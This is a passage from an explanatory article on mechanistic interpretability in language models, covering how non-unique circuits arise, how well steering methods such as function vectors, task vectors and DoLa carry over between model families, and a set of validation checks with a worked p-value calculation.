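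Later papers disagree more about how much this matters than about whether it happens in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are also non-unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, because many different sets of contributions have nearly the same sum. For example, if four connections contribute 3, 1, 2 and 2 to a score that must reach 4, either the first two or the last two are enough. The proof does not show how often a search will find such circuits.

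*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, which is encouraging for a well-known fact such as Barcelona's country. However, setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' activations with those from other inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues more generally that evidence for a circuit does not hold up when the analysis is changed in equally defensible ways. It also cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which structurally different circuits implemented the same computation, so two searches that return different lists of heads may have found the same mechanism.

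Méloux and colleagues suggest that any working circuit may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a model. A claim about how the model computes its answer needs more, including a causal reason for leaving out the other components. The number of circuits that qualify also depends on the accuracy required. In the fly-walking simulation, the published circuit was the only one of the smallest sets found that met the strict limit on lost rhythm, but at least three sets met a limit twice as high.

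Repeating the search shows how stable its result is. If two searches return ten heads each and share six, their overlap is 6 out of 14 distinct heads, or 0.43. Heads that recur in nearly every repetition are the safest to report. Only three of seven searches of the fly simulation recovered the published circuit exactly, so a single successful search can be misleading.

### Whether a result holds in other models

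Da Silva and colleagues tested three methods for changing a model's output, using up to 36 models from 14 families. All three rely on assumptions about where models process information. Besides function vectors, they tested task vectors, a method that copies the whole residual stream at one layer from a prompt with examples into one without. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which the inserted vector recovered at least 50%, or at least 90%, of the model's accuracy with five examples.

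| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 20 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 52 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 35 |

These figures are biased upward because the experimenters reported the best layer for each combination. When the method fails, the model may still have a localized mechanism, since adding a vector at one layer may be a poor way to activate it. But the variation between models shows that success in one family is weak evidence about another.

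The third method, DoLa, compares the final prediction with one from an earlier layer, on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually. It clearly improved truthfulness scores in the original Llama and in Pythia, but helped little in the other eight models tested. In the models the experimenters examined, right and wrong answers tended to become likely at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to tell them apart. They found no architectural difference that explained why DoLa helped some models more than others.

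Comparing two models also requires deciding which components correspond. Head 7 in layer 10 of one model need not correspond to the head with the same number in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats having the same function as the minimum standard and forming at a similar point in training as further evidence. In the Barcelona example, this means repeating the search in the second model and checking whether it also has heads that read from the city and output the country.

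### Checks for a finished search

| Check | Experiment | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keep the listed components active and give everything else its Beijing activation | The list lacks something the answer needs |
| Necessity | In the Barcelona run, give all the listed components their Beijing activations | A copy or another route exists outside the list |
| Minimality | Drop one component at a time and repeat the sufficiency test | The list contains components that add nothing |
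| Random components | Repeat the tests with random sets of equal size from the same layers | Almost any set would pass |
| New prompts | Use cities and wordings that played no part in the search | The list fits only the search prompts |
| Other seeds and models | Repeat the search in models with other random starting weights, sizes or families | The result is an accident of one training run |
| A second route | Start from a gradient ranking, trace backwards from the output, or shuffle the groups | An early stage discarded something important |

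R and S show why the first three checks belong together:

| List | Sufficient | Necessary | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| R alone | yes | no | yes |
| S alone | yes | no | yes |
| R and S | yes | yes | no |

No list of components passes all three tests. R alone is enough to explain one way the model reaches "Spain", but someone who wants to block the answer needs both heads. A component that fails the minimality test may be a copy of another component, so the researcher should record it before dropping it. Self-repair can make the result of the necessity test look worse than it should. Measuring the effect again with later components held at their original outputs shows how much worse.

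A high sufficiency score is weak evidence on its own. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that one can inflate such scores without changing either the predictions or the explanation. A learned direction can also produce its effect through a pathway that is normally dormant. Reporting the score with none of the listed components active helps, because the parts left intact may already produce much of the answer.

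The random sets provide a p-value. If $b$ of $N$ random sets score at least as well as the list, then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + N}$$

If three of 199 random sets score at least as high as the list the search found, $p$ = (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. The random sets must come from the same layers as the list, or the test may show only that those layers matter. The prompts must also be new, because the search selected the list for its high score on the old ones.

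Most of these checks take few runs compared with the search. For the list of 46 components and 100 prompts, testing sufficiency and necessity takes 200 runs, testing minimality takes 4,600, and testing 199 random sets for both sufficiency and necessity takes 39,800. These total about 2% of the 2.1 million runs in the staged search of Pythia-2.8B. Repeating the search by another route or in another model takes far more runs, but only a new search can find components that the first one discarded. None of these checks shows whether the weights store the link.
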